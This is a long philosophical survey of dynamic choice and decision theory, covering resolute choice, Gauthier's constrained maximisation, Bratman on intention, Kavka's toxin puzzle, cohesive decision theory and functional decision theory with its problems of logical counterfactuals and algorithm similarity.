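Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent keeps to her plan because she adopted it, and McClennen's main argument is that she can protect herself wherever a sophisticated agent can, while giving up less. Suppose the hitchhiker can hire a device for $5,000 that will force her to pay the driver. A sophisticated hitchhiker hires it and gets home $6,000 poorer, while a resolute hitchhiker simply resolves to pay and gets home $1,000 poorer. Andreou reaches the same conclusion in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*: if rational agents can resolve on a course and follow through, they may not need to pay to remove their own alternatives.

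This explains why the hitchhiker in the desert would like to be resolute, but McClennen also needs to give her a reason to stay resolute in the city. According to Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thinks the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier self's resolve when doing so gives the best outcome for the two of them together. Piper adds that the agent must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it. In the example, resoluteness has saved $5,000, and the hitchhiker at the cash machine values that money as much as she did in the desert.

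However, she would save another $1,000 by walking away. McClennen compares a resolute life with a sophisticated one, but by the time she reaches the cash machine she can no longer choose between those lives and can only pay or refuse.

### Gauthier's farmers

David Gauthier came to a similar view through moral philosophy. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he defended *constrained maximisation*. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements that benefit everyone involved, provided she expects the others to keep them too, whereas a straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever she would gain by doing so.

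In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) sets out Gauthier's argument in order to attack it. An agent would do best if she seemed trustworthy but cheated whenever that benefited her. But Gauthier thinks people are too "translucent" for this, since others can often tell what they intend. Straightforward maximisers, who are disposed to cheat in this way, therefore miss out on beneficial agreements, so it is better to be a constrained maximiser, who is disposed to keep them. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to act on this disposition even when doing so is worse for the agent.

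Gauthier later gave a more careful version of the argument in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week after that, and both would do better if they harvested together. The first farmer is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, and she doesn't care about her neighbour or her local reputation. Once he has helped her, helping him back will only leave her worse off. She knows this now, so she can't sincerely assure him that she will do it. He can tell when she is insincere, so they each harvest alone.

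An objector might suggest that the farmer should get herself to believe, falsely, that she will have good reason to help. Gauthier replies that a theory of rationality is in trouble if rational people have to trick themselves to do well. He proposes judging ways of deliberating by their whole effect on how the agent's life goes, including the acts they make possible. A farmer who deliberates in a way that allows sincere assurances gets help with her harvest. Her way of deliberating is therefore rational, and so is the act it leads to, helping her neighbour in return.

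### Which commitments to keep

Gauthier doesn't think people should keep every commitment. Someone who promises to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break her promise. He considers a rule that people should keep only the commitments it was rational to make, but finds it too lax. A buyer might offer $100 for something when she should have known the seller would take $50. Under this rule, she could accept the goods and then refuse to pay because her offer was too high, so nobody who knew she followed it would sell her anything.

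His solution is to compare keeping the commitment with never having made one. Let K be how well the agent now expects her life to go if she keeps her commitment, and N how well she would have expected it to go if she had made no such commitment.

- If K ≥ N, she should keep it.
- If K < N, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is best for her now.

The comparison doesn't include what she could gain by breaking the commitment. The buyer should pay the $100 if the goods are worth at least that much to her. The hitchhiker should also pay, since K is −$1,000 and N is −$1,000,000.

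The test gives a more mixed result in Newcomb's problem with clear boxes. Suppose the agent has resolved to leave the $1,000 whatever she sees, and the predictor has taken this into account. If the large box is full, K is $1,000,000. Without the resolution she would have taken both boxes and averaged $11,000, so she should keep to it. If the large box is empty, K is zero and she should take the $1,000. The best policy also requires this under the predictor's usual rule. But if he rewards only people who would leave the $1,000 even beside an empty box, Gauthier's agent can't qualify, because she knows she would abandon her resolution in that case.

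### Bad luck and failed threats

Gauthier discusses the same limitation using an example about luck. If two people help each other, the agent gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the other person doesn't help, she gets 5. Promising to return his help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to her, so she would like to make that promise. But if her luck is bad, K is 0 and N is 5, and she should break it. The most she can sincerely offer is to return his help if her luck is good. He gets 10 if she returns his help, 0 if she doesn't, and 9 if he never helps her. Her offer is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, so he turns it down and she gets 5.

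An agent who judged whole policies in advance would accept the bad branch for the sake of the good one. Gauthier once held a similar view, that an agent should keep any commitment that was rational to make given what she knew at the time. He gave it up because of what it implies about threats.

In another of his farming stories, two neighbours jointly maintain a lane. One plans to stop helping, and the other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if he does. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she has no usable lane. She would prefer to maintain it alone, as she would have done had she never made the threat, so K is less than N. She should therefore not carry out the threat, and if she knows this she can't sincerely make it. Promises are different because an agent has to keep a promise only after it has worked, but has to carry out a threat only after it has failed.

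Gauthier allows for some threats by applying the test to general policies. A firm may lose money by retaliating against a price-cutter today and still be better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliation. But applying the test to policies can't justify what he calls an "apocalyptic" threat, which would bring disaster on the agent herself if she carried it out, because the disaster would outweigh everything her policy had gained her. He concedes that making such a threat might be her best option in advance, and concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent's acts will look best from every point in time.

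### Intentions that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman gives plans a more modest role. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he argues that people need plans because deliberation takes time and effort, and because they have to coordinate with one another and with their own later acts. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday can then work out how to get to the airport. Her intention would be of little use if she kept reconsidering when to fly.

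Bratman imagines deciding to go to the theatre rather than a piano concert and then finding that the tickets cost more than he expected. On reflection he might now prefer the concert. But reflection takes time and effort, especially when other plans depend on this one, and the gain from switching may not justify it. People rarely calculate whether it does. They rely on habits about when to reconsider. Bratman holds that if those habits serve someone well enough in the long run, it is reasonable for her to go ahead without reconsidering, even if she would have changed her mind had she stopped to think. She does have to reconsider in some cases, such as when she finds out that she can't do what she intended.

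Bratman and McClennen both appeal to the long-run benefits of sticking to plans, but Bratman restricts the appeal to cases in which the agent doesn't stop to deliberate. He wants to avoid a version of what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is following a useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. Bratman suggests that McClennen's unrestricted approach may be more suitable for designing an artificial planner with limited resources.

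In later work, Bratman turned to agents who do stop and think. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, he rejects resolute choice because it prevents people from responding to a new ranking of their options. He rejects sophisticated choice because it can't explain why people should sometimes hold out against their present ranking. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), he adds the condition that, at the end of the plan, the agent would be glad if she had stuck to it and would regret it if she had not. A smoker who has resolved to quit may meet this condition even while she badly wants a cigarette.

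### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case that divides these views. A billionaire offers an agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, the money will reach her account tomorrow morning. She may then change her mind and keep the money without drinking. She may not bind herself to drink, for example by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't, or use tricks such as hypnosis.

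If she would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, the outcomes are worth the following to her:

| | Intended to drink at midnight | Did not intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| Doesn't drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Not drinking dominates drinking, just as two-boxing dominates one-boxing. But Newcomb's predictor rewards the agent for what he expects her to do, whereas the billionaire rewards her for what she intends. In principle she could intend to drink, collect the million and then change her mind. She can't plan to do this, though, because someone who plans to change her mind in the morning doesn't intend to drink.

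Kavka thinks that a rational agent will find it impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to form the intention. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning. By tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, so she will have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to. She knows this tonight. Nobody can intend to do something that she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do. She therefore can't form the intention, and she doesn't get the money. Kavka compares intentions with beliefs. People can't believe whatever they like, because evidence constrains their beliefs, and they likewise can't intend whatever they like, because their reasons for acting constrain their intentions.

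"Right kind of reasons" accounts offer an explanation for this. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, they hold that a reason to form an intention must be a reason to do the intended act. The million dollars is a reason to want the intention, but not a reason to drink.

A sophisticated agent is in the position Kavka describes. She foresees that she would not drink, and the contract prevents her from binding herself, so she gets nothing. According to Levy, McClennen treats the puzzle as a coordination problem between the agent tonight and the same agent tomorrow. A resolute agent solves it by planning to drink and then drinking.

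Gauthier's test leads to the same act, since K is $990,000 and N is $0. He also asks opponents to imagine that the billionaire allowed binding. The agent could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would agree to that for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational to decide to drink and avoid the unpleasant night. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

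The couch shows how valuable a settled intention to drink would be. It doesn't show that drinking is rational, because an agent strapped to the couch has no decision left to make when the toxin arrives.

Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin puzzle, and Levy reads Bratman as sympathetic to Kavka's argument. Good habits of not reconsidering don't help the agent, because she can see what is wrong with drinking the toxin before she forms any intention. She also fails the no-regret condition, since she will regret drinking the next day if she does it and be glad if she doesn't.

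Whether someone can form an intention that she expects to have reason to drop depends on which premise is right. Levy mentions an alternative to the one above: nobody can intend to do what she *knows she will not do*. This would allow an agent to intend to drink even if she thinks drinking is irrational, as long as she expects to do it out of stubbornness. The alternative seems more plausible, because people sometimes intend to do things they consider foolish. If it is right, most people can't form the intention because they expect to act on their reason for not drinking. Under either premise, someone who sincerely accepts Gauthier's theory can form the intention and win the million, whether or not the theory is true.

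Hinchman (2015), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, considers how an intention could make it rational to follow through even when the agent would abandon it if she reconsidered. He argues that someone who intends an act expects her later self to be "swept along" by a story in which she takes part. Even this may not be enough to win the million in the toxin puzzle. Levy quotes an earlier paper in which Hinchman says that nobody can intend to drink the toxin without ignorance, obvious irrationality or outside help.

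### Acting as one would have bound oneself

Someone who comes across the clear boxes without warning has no plan to keep. Piper thinks resolute choice can still cover some such cases. For example, a woman who has committed herself to being a man's friend should drive him to hospital as though she had resolved to, even if she had never considered that he might need it. Meacham's cohesive decision theory requires no earlier commitment at all. The agent should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do.

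He defines a *comprehensive strategy* as a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, her current utilities and the acts available to her. The value of a strategy CS is:

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

Here the wᵢ are possible worlds, iu gives the agent's initial utilities, and ic(wᵢ : CS) is the initial probability of wᵢ on the supposition that she follows the strategy. The theory has an evidential version and a causal version, which interpret that supposition differently. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present situation.

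In the toxin puzzle, a strategy that includes drinking is worth $990,000 if following it would lead her to intend to drink at midnight, and a strategy that includes not drinking is worth nothing, so she should drink. With the clear boxes, she should leave the $1,000 according to the evidential version. Meacham counts this among the theory's counterintuitive results. The theory permits Eve, who has infinitely many pieces of apple, to stop at some point. The rules of Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman would require her to stop only if she had planned to.

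The theory has to specify which beliefs count as initial. Meacham considers using the first beliefs the agent ever had, but thinks this would be arbitrary. He prefers her "ur-priors", the degrees of belief she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion of using the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. The choice can affect what she should do. If she were born knowing what was in the boxes, her first beliefs would give her no reason to leave the $1,000, but her ur-priors still would not settle what the boxes contained.

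Cohesive decision theory closely resembles updateless decision theory (UDT), the view that an agent should follow the policy that looks best given her beliefs before any observation. Both theories evaluate complete policies from an earlier standpoint, which may be long past, and neither requires the agent to have made a plan at that time.

A natural objection is that she should do what is reasonable given what she believes now. Meacham replies that her current beliefs matter because they help determine which decision problem she is in, and therefore which act the strategy assigns. If the critic means that she should maximise expected utility by her current beliefs, he says, the critic is just assuming that standard decision theory is correct. He thinks we should judge his theory by whether it gives the right answers in particular cases.

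That is a fair standard, but the theory does not always meet it. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there.

### A benefit already collected

The main objection to all these theories is that having made a plan gives the agent no reason to follow it once she has collected its benefit. The farmer's harvest is in, the million is in the bank, the hitchhiker is safely in the city, and nothing these agents do now can change that.

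Parfit supports the objection with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to make the other his slave by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. She protects herself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and this saves her life. Later a rescue party lands on the beach. In a momentary lapse, the man threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If she hands it over, she will soon be free.

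Under Gauthier's test, she should apparently refuse. Her commitment to ignoring threats has given her extra years of life, so even if she dies now, she will have done better than she would have without it. Parfit finds it absurd that she should die over a coconut because a disposition once saved her. Gauthier could say instead that she should act on a disposition only while having it still benefits her. But then she could also break any promise she could break secretly, since the benefits of being trustworthy usually come when people make agreements, before they have to keep them.

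Levy makes a similar point about the toxin. Gauthier holds that intending to drink it and then drinking it is rational as a whole course of action, because the outcome is better than that of the alternative course. Levy argues that, by the same standard, we should compare drinking with not drinking, and drinking has the worse outcome. He thinks a rational course of action can include an irrational act.

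Gauthier replies that acts, unlike beliefs, have no standard of their own. A belief is true or false regardless of how someone arrived at it. He thinks an act is rational only if a rational way of deliberating supports it, and a way of deliberating is rational only if it serves the agent's aims overall. Levy objects that Gauthier assumes this without arguing for it. Parfit adds that people should also acquire useful dispositions according to the ordinary self-interest theory. The two theories differ only about whether acting on those dispositions is rational, and the dispositions' usefulness can't settle that question.

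Gauthier also argued that people do better if they believe his theory. Parfit answers that a false theory can be useful to believe. He also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to an early version of the argument, in which the self-interest theory recommends believing Gauthier's theory instead. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict. If the self-interest theory is false, its recommendation is no reason to believe Gauthier's.

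A defender could give up some of Gauthier's claims to save the rest. Parfit allows that talk of commitment makes some sense for promises. A defender could therefore hold that an agent should accept a loss only if others gave her the benefit in return for that very act. The driver gave the hitchhiker a lift in return for $1,000, so she should pay. Nobody did anything for the woman on the island in return for her refusing to hand over this coconut, so she can give it up. The drawback is that Gauthier's firm would no longer have a reason to retaliate against today's price-cutter, because its past profits came from its general policy.

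Even with this restriction, the hitchhiker's reason to pay concerns something that has already happened. Gauthier does not claim that paying now helps bring about her rescue, and anyone who thinks reasons for acting must come from what the act will achieve can still argue that she should keep the money.

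## Choosing the output of one's decision algorithm

Defenders of FDT think the hitchhiker has a reason to pay because of what her choice achieves. They agree with causal decision theorists that she should compare what would happen under each option, but they think she is choosing the output of her decision algorithm, on which both her act at the cash machine and the driver's earlier forecast depend. If the output were "refuse", the driver would probably have foreseen it and left her in the desert. So she can have a reason to pay even if she never made a plan or a promise.

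### Timeless decision theory

The idea had a forerunner. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, took up a question that Nozick had put to one-boxers. Some problems look like Newcomb's, yet the dominant act in them seems clearly right. What makes Newcomb's problem different? In Yudkowsky's example, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection:

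| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Learning that someone chews gum is bad news, because most chewers have the gene. But the agent is safer if she chews, whether or not she has it. Causal decision theorists say the same reasoning applies to taking both boxes, since she can't influence yesterday's forecast any more than she can influence her genes.

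Yudkowsky answers Nozick by considering what a CDT agent would bind herself to do. Before the forecast, she would bind herself to one-boxing, but she would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, because doing so wouldn't change her genes. The two cases differ because only the forecast depends on how the agent decides.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) builds this difference into a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Yudkowsky adds nodes that stand for the results of computations, including the agent's decision. In Newcomb's problem, the node for her decision is linked to both the forecast and her act. In the gum problem, it is linked to her act but not to her genes. A TDT agent therefore takes one box and chews gum.

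### Calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as the successor to TDT. FDT relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one answer can be fairly sure of the other, but not certain, because a cosmic ray might have hit a circuit. Similarly, if a predictor's model of an agent is imperfect, the link between them is weaker but still exists.

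Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculators at opposite ends of the universe would match even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, so the match does not depend on a common cause in the history of engineering.

They treat causal dependence as a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's answer would write something different if the answer were different. Coincidences don't count as dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

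### The formula

FDT is easiest to understand beside CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares write the two theories like this:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(*FDT(P, G, x)* = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph of what depends on what, x for what she has observed, and V for the value of the outcome. E is the expected value, and "argmaxₐ" gives the option a with the highest expected value. The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To apply do(X = a), the agent sets X to a in her model, recalculates everything downstream of X in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged.

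The italicised expression in the second formula names a variable in the agent's model, which stands for whatever her decision procedure outputs when it runs on her beliefs and observations. The apparent circularity is not a problem, because she can have a name for the output before she knows what it is, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how a model can contain an accurate representation of itself.

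The theories differ in what they let vary when the agent considers an option:

| | What she supposes | What varies with it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | That she has done the act | Everything correlated with the act | Only what is uncorrelated with it |
| CDT | That her act is different | The effects of the act | Everything else, including the forecast |
| FDT | That her function's output is different | Everything that depends on the output, including her act and accurate forecasts of it | Everything else, including things that merely correlate with her act |

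CDT and FDT also treat observations differently. A CDT agent who sees something rules out the possibilities in which she would have seen something else. An FDT agent uses her observation only to work out which variable to set, namely the output of her function for that observation.

### Twins, boxes and cigarettes

Suppose an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are:

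| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other twin does, so a CDT agent defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent considers the output of the function that she and her twin both compute. If it is "cooperate", they both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it is "defect", they both defect and she gets $1,000. The same function can't give different outputs for the same input, so she ignores the outcomes in which they choose differently, and she cooperates.

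In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, which is in effect her twin. Setting the function's output to one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and setting it to two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000, so she takes one box. An EDT agent gets the same figures by treating her act as evidence about what is in the box, whereas an FDT agent gets them because the forecast depends on the output she is choosing.

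The two theories disagree about the smoking lesion problem, which resembles Yudkowsky's gum problem. A lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and surviving is worth $1,000,000. Suppose everyone who smokes has the lesion and nobody else does. An EDT agent then values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she refrains.

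An FDT agent smokes. The lesion doesn't model her reasoning, so her probability p of having it is the same whichever output she considers:

- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000
- Smoke: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000 + $1,000

(In the paper's fuller model, only people with the lesion enjoy smoking, so the expected gain is p × $1,000. The choice is the same.)

The smoking lesion problem is a weak case against EDT. Eells objected that it requires the agent to be unsure of her own desires, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is contrived. They also point out that if she lives among EDT agents, none of them smoke, so the correlation that worries her can't exist. They recommend that philosophers drop the problem.

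A better example is XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. Once it has arrived, paying would prove that she has no termites, so an EDT agent pays.

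An FDT agent refuses to pay, because whether she has termites doesn't depend on her output. Let t be the probability of termites, and suppose the predictor never errs. If her policy is to pay, her expected loss is t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, it is t × $1,000,000. Refusing saves her $1,000 whenever the house has no termites. A CDT agent also refuses, so FDT agrees with CDT here, whereas it agrees with EDT in the original Newcomb problem.

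### Second thoughts

The formula also shows why an FDT agent who is nearly sure that the opaque box is full doesn't go on to take both.

To evaluate taking both boxes, she has to suppose that the function she is computing outputs "take both". The forecast depends on that output, so the box is probably empty in the scenario she imagines, however sure she is that it is actually full. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this supposition to asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false. If she recalculates a second before she acts, the expected payoffs are still $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

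Under FDT, reconsidering is one more step in the computation that the predictor modelled, so there is no last moment when the forecast is settled but the decision is still open.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who relies only on the agent's intention at breakfast may miss a change of mind at noon. But if she formed that intention by working out what she would do at noon, both the intention and the forecast depend on the function she computes at noon, so she should still take one box. Now suppose a consideration occurs to her at noon that played no part in her intention or the forecast. If nothing links the forecast to how she responds to that consideration, FDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

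Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument on similar grounds. The causal decision theorist varies the act while holding the forecast fixed, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336. They add that dominance can't be a neutral test between theories, because every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own version of dominance. If the forecast varies with the output, for example, one-boxing does better.

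A two-boxer can answer that her version isn't arbitrary. It holds fixed what is physically in the box, which is what a well-meaning friend who had looked inside would use to advise her.

### Leaving money in plain view

With clear boxes, the agent's model has one variable for her output on seeing a full box and another for an empty one. When she sees $1,000,000 in the large box, she sets the first variable. Whether the box is full depends on the forecast, which depends on the variable she is setting, so she doesn't take it as given that the box is full.

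Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and she would take both boxes if the large one were empty. If her output for a full box is to leave the $1,000, he correctly fills it 99% of the time and she gets $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time he leaves it empty and she gets $1,000:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

If her output is to take both, he wrongly fills the large box 1% of the time and she gets $1,001,000. The other 99% of the time it is empty and she gets $1,000:

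0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she leaves the $1,000 behind.

Oddly, the agent declines to take both full boxes because of a scenario in which she would probably be looking at an empty one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT sometimes evaluates an act entirely by scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. In his example, someone refuses to pay a blackmailer because, if FDT recommended refusing, the blackmailer probably wouldn't have approached her. Schwarz infers that FDT can't just be CDT with a different account of what would happen if she did the act, since it is trivially true that if she did it, she would do it. She instead evaluates the supposition that FDT has a certain output.

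Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, finds the resulting advice "insane", because the agent can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she is doing what she would have wanted to commit herself to in advance. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### Supposing the impossible

All these calculations start from a graph whose arrows are already correct. Drawing the arrows requires knowing what would be different if the agent's function had a different output. But a function's output for a given input is logically necessary. If the agent's function outputs "cooperate", it could no more have output "defect" than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159. FDT therefore needs *logical counterfactuals*, claims about what would be true if a computation had a different output from the one it must have.

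Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any logical statement and gives the agent's probabilities supposing the statement is true. They don't know how to define one, so their formula takes a graph of subjunctive dependence as given. Pearl had worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for these graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

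They considered avoiding the impossible supposition by having the agent suppose that she uses a *different* function, which is at least possible. But the predictor forecasts the function she really uses, so she would also have to suppose that he predicts as if that function behaved like the other one. This brings back the impossible supposition.

They still regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians can reason about the supposition that the twin prime conjecture is false, even though it may turn out to be contradictory. People are also fairly good at judging how others' predictions depend on what they do. The comparison with mathematicians works best while the agent is still undecided between the two outputs. Once she is nearly certain that she will take one box, she has to suppose something she believes to be false, and her answer to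 second thoughts depends on reasoning correctly from that supposition.

In a sense, any deterministic agent faces this difficulty. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a robot that guarantees delivery by the shortest route and then takes an hour. The customer argues in court that another route would have taken 15 minutes, and the robot answers that the other route would have taken six hours. Nobody can check either claim against what happened. Since the robot is deterministic, it was logically impossible for it to take the other route. CDT handles this by cutting the act off from its causes and leaving the past as it was. FDT can't treat the agent's output this way, because the forecast has to change along with the output.

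Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good model of how to suppose something impossible. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose a falsehood and accept whatever follows, but everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By this method, if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An FDT agent must somehow accept the inference about the empty box and reject the others.

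He also thinks her probabilities would become incoherent, since she would be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by Joyce about expected utility applies to FDT, but the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

Schwarz also worries about what happens to FDT's other recommendations when an agent supposes that it recommends a different act in her problem from the one it actually recommends. If she can't assume that the others stay the same, she might choose an act in her problem because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

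He suggests that she could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This involves no contradiction, since some possible agents do choose A. It would also bring FDT closer to Meacham's theory, which compares the strategies an agent might follow.

jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, goes further and argues that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist. The essay, published in October, considers mathematical systems that can prove facts about computer programs, such as Peano arithmetic. If a program halts on some input and returns 5, the system can prove that it does. A "computational logical counterfactual" is a claim about what would be true if the program had returned 6. If we simply add "it returns 6" to the system, we get a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from that. On jessicata's view, the problem of finding the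 right counterfactuals isn't well posed, so FDT is ill-defined. The criticism is aimed at the 2017 formula and does not cover TDT, UDT or versions of EDT that use logical facts.

The contradiction alone isn't decisive, because an agent can avoid deriving it if her model, like the graphs in the FDT paper, contains a node for the output but not the arithmetic that fixes its value. But then she needs some basis for deciding which arrows lead from that node, and she can't appeal to the true logical counterfactuals if there aren't any.

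This gap would remain even if everyone agreed that leaving the $1,000 was sensible. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek therefore treats it as a separate challenge from FDT's counterintuitive recommendations. Wei Dai, who proposed the related theory UDT, also says in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* that it is unclear what metaphysics makes sense for logical counterfactuals.

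### When are two algorithms the same?

Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full statement of FDT also requires a theory of when algorithms are similar. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the difficulty with a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two calculators give different answers if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same answers if it has the opposite meaning abroad. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether they run the same algorithm.

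The stricter the standard for counting as the same algorithm, the less depends on the agent's output. If only exact copies count, FDT will agree with CDT about nearly any predictor the agent is likely to meet. A looser standard can lead to strange results, as in Schwarz's case Procreation. Someone knows that having a child would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT recommends having the child, and he ends up much worse off than a CDT agent would.

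A defender might say that his father had different beliefs and evidence, and so computed a different function. That is plausible for any real father and son. But Schwarz stipulates that their choices are the same, and without an account of similarity we can't say how much their beliefs and evidence must differ for the functions to be different.

Agents who all accept FDT might still run different algorithms. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) imagines 1,000 agents with identical decision procedures, each of whom knows her own serial number. Any of them may volunteer by paying $1. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000, and the volunteers get nothing. Having exactly one volunteer is best, but any of the 1,000 agents would do equally well, and the FDT paper does not specify how to break ties. Agents who all break ties in the same way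 will pick the same volunteer, but agents whose methods differ may end up with several volunteers or none.

This coordination also requires each agent to choose a policy covering every serial number. According to loops, an FDT agent who chose only the output for her own number would probably treat the others' choices as independent and refuse to volunteer. Yudkowsky and Soares state their formula in terms of acts but say in a footnote that they prefer the version that selects policies.

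### Pragmatic FDT

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay from mid-2026, answers MacAskill and Schwarz by giving up the search for a general definition of sameness. A pragmatic FDT agent uses only those connections that she can find, check and exploit. She decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected utility. This is her default.
2. She looks for mappings between her own decision process and other processes in the world that are likely to hold.
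3. For each mapping, she finds the best way of responding to her inputs, on the assumption that the other process responds correspondingly. She allows for the chance that the mapping doesn't hold, in which case the world behaves as CDT assumes.
4. She adopts the best response she has found if it beats the default. Otherwise, she keeps the default.

A mapping φ relabels the inputs and outputs of one process, f, as those of another, g. The mapping holds if g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹, that is, if translating an input of g into f's terms, applying f, and translating the result back gives the same answer as applying g. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the outputs. The agent can predict one calculator's output from the other's without deciding what the minus sign means.

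The mapping need not cover everything. Two negotiators from the same culture may be alike only in how they respond to a low offer, and that may be all the agent needs to know. The agent can check a mapping between two programs by comparing their code, or by trying a wide range of inputs and looking for one where they differ. If someone claims to be a reliable predictor, she can use randomised trials to test whether he is tracking her decisions or only something correlated with them.

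This gives clear advice in some cases. If the predictor simulates the agent, she should take one box. If he relies on a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, she should take both, because she has no evidence that the gene would differ if she decided differently.

MacAskill objected that FDT would suddenly switch from two-boxing to one-boxing as a predictor gradually became more sophisticated. The essay accepts that such switches happen and explains that they occur where a usable mapping appears or changes. FDT may even switch back. An agent clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation does best to take one box if she is and both if she isn't.

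Her choice depends heavily on which mappings she judges likely to hold. Suppose she gives probability w to the predictor simulating her perfectly, and otherwise regards the contents of the box as independent of her choice. If the simulation is real, one-boxing is worth $999,000 more than two-boxing. If it isn't, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less. She should take one box if 999,000w > 1,000(1 − w), which means w > 0.001. With these stakes, even a mapping she thinks is almost certainly false can determine what she does. Whether she considers it at all depends on how she interprets "likely", which the essay leaves to ordinary reasoning and common sense.

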